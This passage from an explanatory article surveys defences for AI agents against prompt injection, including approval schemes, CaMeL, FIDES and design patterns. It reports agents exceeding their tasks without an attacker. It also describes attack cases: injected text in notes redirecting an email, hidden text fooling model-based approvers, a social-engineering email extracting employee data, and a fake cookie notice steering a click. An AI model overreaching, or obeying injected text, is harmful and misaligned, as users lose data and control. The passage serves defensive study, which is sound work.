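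All three companies issued fixes, but SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public projects. Meged recommends checking trust again wherever a later step uses an earlier step's output, rather than relying on the first approval. Operators can start by tracing where an agent's output goes and checking whether the next step has more privileges.

### Approval by a person

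A person can notice problems that no rule covers, such as a payment that makes no sense this week. When Shi and colleagues had a person review Progent's first policy and every expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to 0%. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the person had few changes to review.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 systems and found that most ask the user to approve individual commands or calls. MiniScope grouped related functions to ask less often, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use it still needed confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's habits.

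People respond to constant permission requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files.

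Standing approvals can cause new leaks. Claude Code lets developers choose not to be asked again about a command and saves that choice in a settings file. If the command contains a password, the file may contain it too. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 such files on public GitHub pages, containing 1,379 different secrets. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, pointed out that the program excludes the file from publication by default, so developers must have added it themselves.

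Letting users write their own rules may not help either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways for people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent: approving each action, leaving the decision to a model, or writing rules in plain language. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), among the 113 participants, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

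That agent exceeded its task without an attacker's help, and the participants' rules were much vaguer than a list of bank accounts. The study is therefore weak evidence against a fixed policy written by an operator, but it is a good reason not to have ordinary users write policies.

Better requests might improve people's decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that a request should restate what the user wanted, apply only to the exact action shown, and describe what that action and the earlier steps would do together. A developer who saw "this will publish the output of a command that read your keys" would have a fair chance of stopping the kind of leak Meged found.

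### Approval by another model

Several coding agents now let a model approve actions that it judges safe. This saves the user's attention, and a model can assess free text that a fixed list can't cover. In the study with 113 participants, the model blocked more overreach than the users' own rules did.

However, an attacker may also be able to manipulate the reviewing model. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute showed that text hidden in a code library could cause the automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex to classify a harmful action as safe, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Reviewing models can also make mistakes when there is no attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a benchmark in which automated reviewers missed some actions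 that went beyond deliberately ambiguous requests.

After the Apiiro report, Cherny recommended automatic approval over saved permission rules, but agreed with a reader that automatic approval could expose secrets in the same way. A model's mistakes are also harder to predict than a fixed rule's. An operator can read a list of accounts and see which payouts it allows, but can only estimate a model's decisions by testing it.

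The shop's assistant should be able to send money only to accounts on the approved list, because the correct accounts are known and no email should be able to change them. Requests to add an account are rare, so a person can review them. A model is most useful for checking the text of outgoing messages, because a fixed rule has little to compare the text against and a person would soon stop reading it.

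## Keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans

ScopeGate can check a payout because the shop knows its own bank accounts in advance. In many tasks, the valid values aren't known in advance. If a user asks an agent to send a document to an address in some meeting notes, the agent can only get the address from text that an outsider may have changed. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that handles such tasks by separating planning from reading. The model that decides what to do never receives the notes, and ordinary code tracks every value that comes from them.

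### One model that acts and one that reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed the two-model design that CaMeL builds on. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a variable name and returns only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary, the controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer under a second name. The privileged model then sends a command to display the second variable. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the privileged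 model call a tool, because that model never receives the text of the email or the summary.

Willison allowed one exception, in which the privileged model may see an answer from the quarantined model if the controller has verified that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories. Structured outputs could restrict an issue-sorting bot in much the same way. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and more awkward to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

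The split protects the choice of actions but not the values passed to them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this gap. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will then send the document there.

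### How CaMeL handles the address

CaMeL keeps the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs a program one step at a time.

1. The privileged model, or planner, sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
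3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

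Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities. Unlike the capabilities Hardy preferred, a tag describes a value and doesn't itself grant access to anything.

For Bob's document, the planner might write a program like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_reader("Find the document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
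send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the user and Bob are both allowed to read the notes and the document, and the email policy requires the recipient to already have permission to read everything in the message.

| Address the quarantined model returns | Origin on the tag | May this person read the document? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's | Meeting notes | Yes | The email goes out |
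| The attacker's | Meeting notes | No | The interpreter refuses the call or asks the user |

The address has the same origin in both rows, so a simpler policy that accepts only addresses from trusted sources would stop the real address too, and the user would have to approve it. A policy can use the document's list of readers to tell the two cases apart, but only when Bob already has access to the document.

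The attacker could also leave the address alone and change the document's title. Bob would then receive the wrong document, and the policy would allow this if Bob has permission to read it. CaMeL keeps data from people who shouldn't have it, but it can't detect that Bob was sent the wrong document.

The split also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the planner then never sees the notes.

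### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and a Slack team. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and a later version has 949 security tests. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the injected text sits where outsiders' text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and code then checks the simulated accounts for the attack's effects, such as a money transfer. The attack success rate therefore counts only attacks that achieved their goal.

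Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared CaMeL with an undefended agent, using GPT-4o for both.

| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved with no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks solved during attacks | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce its results, so the CaMeL column repeats the published figures, while the other column comes from their own runs. The 29-point loss is therefore approximate. During attacks, CaMeL did slightly better, because injections often disrupt an undefended agent even when they don't achieve the attacker's goal.

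Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of CaMeL's policy checks from that of its split between models. They ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two models, three times each. With the checks off, it solved 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the checks on, it solved 37.5% with each model. Five of the 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, and none of the 588 succeeded with them on.

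Most of the protection in that test came from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include. The policies had little left to stop, and they reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. They are still needed because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance. Someone who knew that an agent used CaMeL would try to change a value inside the plan, like Bob's address, and the policies are meant to stop that kind of attack.

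Two of the five successful attacks were surprising because the plan should have blocked them. The user's task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner could not see the file, so it wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's text to select which branch to run. This let the attacker choose the tool, which the design is supposed to prevent.

AgentDojo is becoming too easy. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) tested a recent model on a selection of the original cases and found that no attack succeeded, even without a defence. On newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and delete injections, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there were probably about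 40 cases, which would mean that one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor.

An operator looking only at these numbers would choose PromptArmor. The argument for CaMeL is that its planner never reads the injected text, so rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker as it might against a detector.

### Stronger models and chains of agents

The loss of useful work seems to shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks that one agent divides among several others. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests ran CaMeL without any policies, so the figures leave out the part that reduced useful work the most in the banking tests.

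They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass text to each other. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an attacker's instruction. The coordinating agent's planner never receives the records, but its program puts the summary into a written request to a notification agent. That agent handles the request as if it came from its user, so its own planner treats the attacker's words as trusted. The notification agent then sends the summary to Julie and also emails the data to an outsider.

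Every agent in the chain ran CaMeL correctly, but the tags were lost at the handoff, much as the read-only restriction was lost when one agent asked another to deal with the invoices. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by dividing each inter-agent request into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which the planner can use but not see. The interpreter refuses any request whose instruction depends on a tool result.

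Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. With GPT-4.1, 36.1% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL. They warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance.

Agents that operate a computer screen are a harder case, because a planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs that covered many alternatives, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

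An attacker can still influence which of the prepared branches runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They demonstrated it with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The plan included a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the tool call specifies only the coordinates of a click, and the effect of the click depends on what is on the screen.

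### FIDES and labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also tracks where data came from. The FIDES planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first, so it can react to some of what the tools return.

FIDES gives each piece of data one label for trust and another for secrecy. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted and either public or secret. A more detailed version lists the people who may have written it and those who may read it. If the agent combines *x* and *y* into *z*, then

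writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One permits a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its arguments come from trusted data. The other permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. An operator can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring the recipient's address to come from trusted data but letting the message body summarise a web page.

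Like CaMeL, FIDES stores untrusted values in variables. But it hides a value only if showing it would make the planner's conversation less trusted or more secret, so the planner can still read a trusted date next to a hidden email body. The planner may also open a hidden value, but the conversation then takes on that value's label, and the policies block later actions that require trusted data.

Sometimes the planner needs only a small fact from the hidden text. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer because it is too short to contain an instruction. A second query puts the event's details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading them. An attacker could still add a false meeting to the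 calendar, but couldn't make the agent send a payment instead.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks solved when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
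| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

No attack succeeded against either agent with the policies on, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. With the policies off, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, because its planner could then open a hidden value and follow instructions in it. FIDES therefore depends more on its policies than CaMeL does. It also benefits from a better model, as its score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model.

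FIDES restricts the contents of messages but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent books a clinic appointment only when a secret test result is positive, the booking reveals the result. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because a rule against them would forbid nearly every visible action after the agent reads a secret.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Many operators need an agent for only one kind of job and can use something simpler than CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

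| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | The results themselves |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for the attacker's own document |
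| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles outside text only as variables | The values in those variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The first action, which the prompt still determines |

Map-reduce suits an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call for each file returns only whether that file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included in the email, but it can't make the agent read or send other files.

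Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current kinds of language model. An operator who accepts this has to decide what the agent will never do, which is easier for an agent that finds invoices than for a personal assistant.

### OpenAI's advice to limit the damage

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) assumes that some manipulation will succeed. It compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds and whom some customers will try to trick. A sensible company trains the employee and also limits the refunds they can issue.

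OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In one example from 2025, an email posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring and told the assistant it was authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside service. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. Filters usually miss such emails because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie.

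The company therefore looks for combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an action, such as following a link, that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. A safeguard in ChatGPT called Safe Url tries to detect when a link would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. When it detects one, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the link and tells the agent to find another way.

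Safe Url is much less strict than CaMeL. ChatGPT's planning model still reads the untrusted text, so an attacker can try to use that text to change the model's plan. Safe Url checks only certain routes, and OpenAI's post gives no figure for how many leaks it misses. But it protects a product in daily use, whereas the 2026 studies of CaMeL tested it on benchmarks.

### Tasks whose plan is in the document

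A user may ask an agent to pay the bill in a file or finish today's items on a to-do list. The planner can't write the steps in advance, because the file or the list determines them. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on data in ways like this, most of them in banking and Slack. A yes-or-no question or a prepared branch is enough for some of these tasks, but not for a to-do list that might contain anything.

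Paying a bill from a file is hard to secure even though the plan is obvious. If an attacker replaces the file with a different payment request, the false account number comes from the same place as the genuine one would. A policy must either block all payments based on the file, including the genuine bill, or allow them all, including the attacker's. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can declare in advance that it will accept certain untrusted values. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both failures were of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL is not meant to stop such attacks.

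Someone has to settle these cases using other information, such as a list of known suppliers. That brings back fixed rules for each call, which now also check where each value came from.

### The work of writing policies

Whoever writes CaMeL's policies must know which data is sensitive, who may read it and which tools have consequences. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that writing and maintaining the policies is a burden, and that approval fatigue remains a problem. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

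Checking one call at a time can also reveal a problem late. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose rules require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL may run a long investigation before refusing the last call. CaMeLoT translates the planner's program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

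Even a good policy fails if the interpreter tags a value incorrectly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could treat an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer text. It also updates tags only on the branch that runs, so if a secret causes a line to be skipped, the variable that line would have changed isn't tagged as depending on the secret. An outsider normally can't make the planner write a program that exploits this, but CaMeL's guarantee still depends on the interpreter's code being correct. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter in the proof language Lean and proved that its tracking is sound.

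### Wrong answers that trigger no action

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES checks whether an answer is true. In Costa and colleagues' example, an email contains an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the agent sends it to the user's colleague. The user chose both the action and the recipient, so the policies allow it. Requiring trusted text in the message would stop this attack but would also block every accurate summary of an outsider's email.

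If the agent only displays its answer, there may be no tool call to check. FIDES treats replies to the user as having no consequences, which is reasonable for stopping unauthorised actions but less so when the user is about to act on the reply. A false hotel review can lead to a bad booking. Willison's 2023 post describes a worse case, in which the quarantined model's text persuades the user to copy encoded private data into an attacker's website, which the agent itself was prevented from doing.

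### Users who ask for someone else's data

CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the planner reads it. Context minimisation, which deletes the prompt before the model replies, helps with some of these attacks, but by then the pasted text has already influenced the plan.

The request may also come from someone with no right to the data. Suppose Quarkslab's medical assistant used CaMeL but still read the database with access to every patient's record. John Doe, patient 1, asks for patient 2's history, and the planner writes a program that fetches record 2 and displays it. The record number is tagged as trusted because it came from the user, and the program does what he asked, so CaMeL has no injection to stop. Patient 1 has no right to read record 2, which Siu and colleagues would write as (patient 1, record 2) ∉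 R, but the tag doesn't show which records he may read.

The hospital could use CaMeL's reader tags to refuse the request, but it would have to fill in the tags from its own permissions, take the patient's identity from the login session, and check the tags both before calling a tool and before displaying an answer. That would mean building an ordinary access check inside the interpreter. With a user-scoped credential, the records service does the check instead and can refuse John Doe whatever program the planner writes.

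The comment hidden in the diabetes study is a different problem, because a user-scoped credential would still let an assistant that followed it misuse John Doe's own record. With CaMeL, the planner would never read the comment and so could not act on it. The assistant therefore needs both protections.
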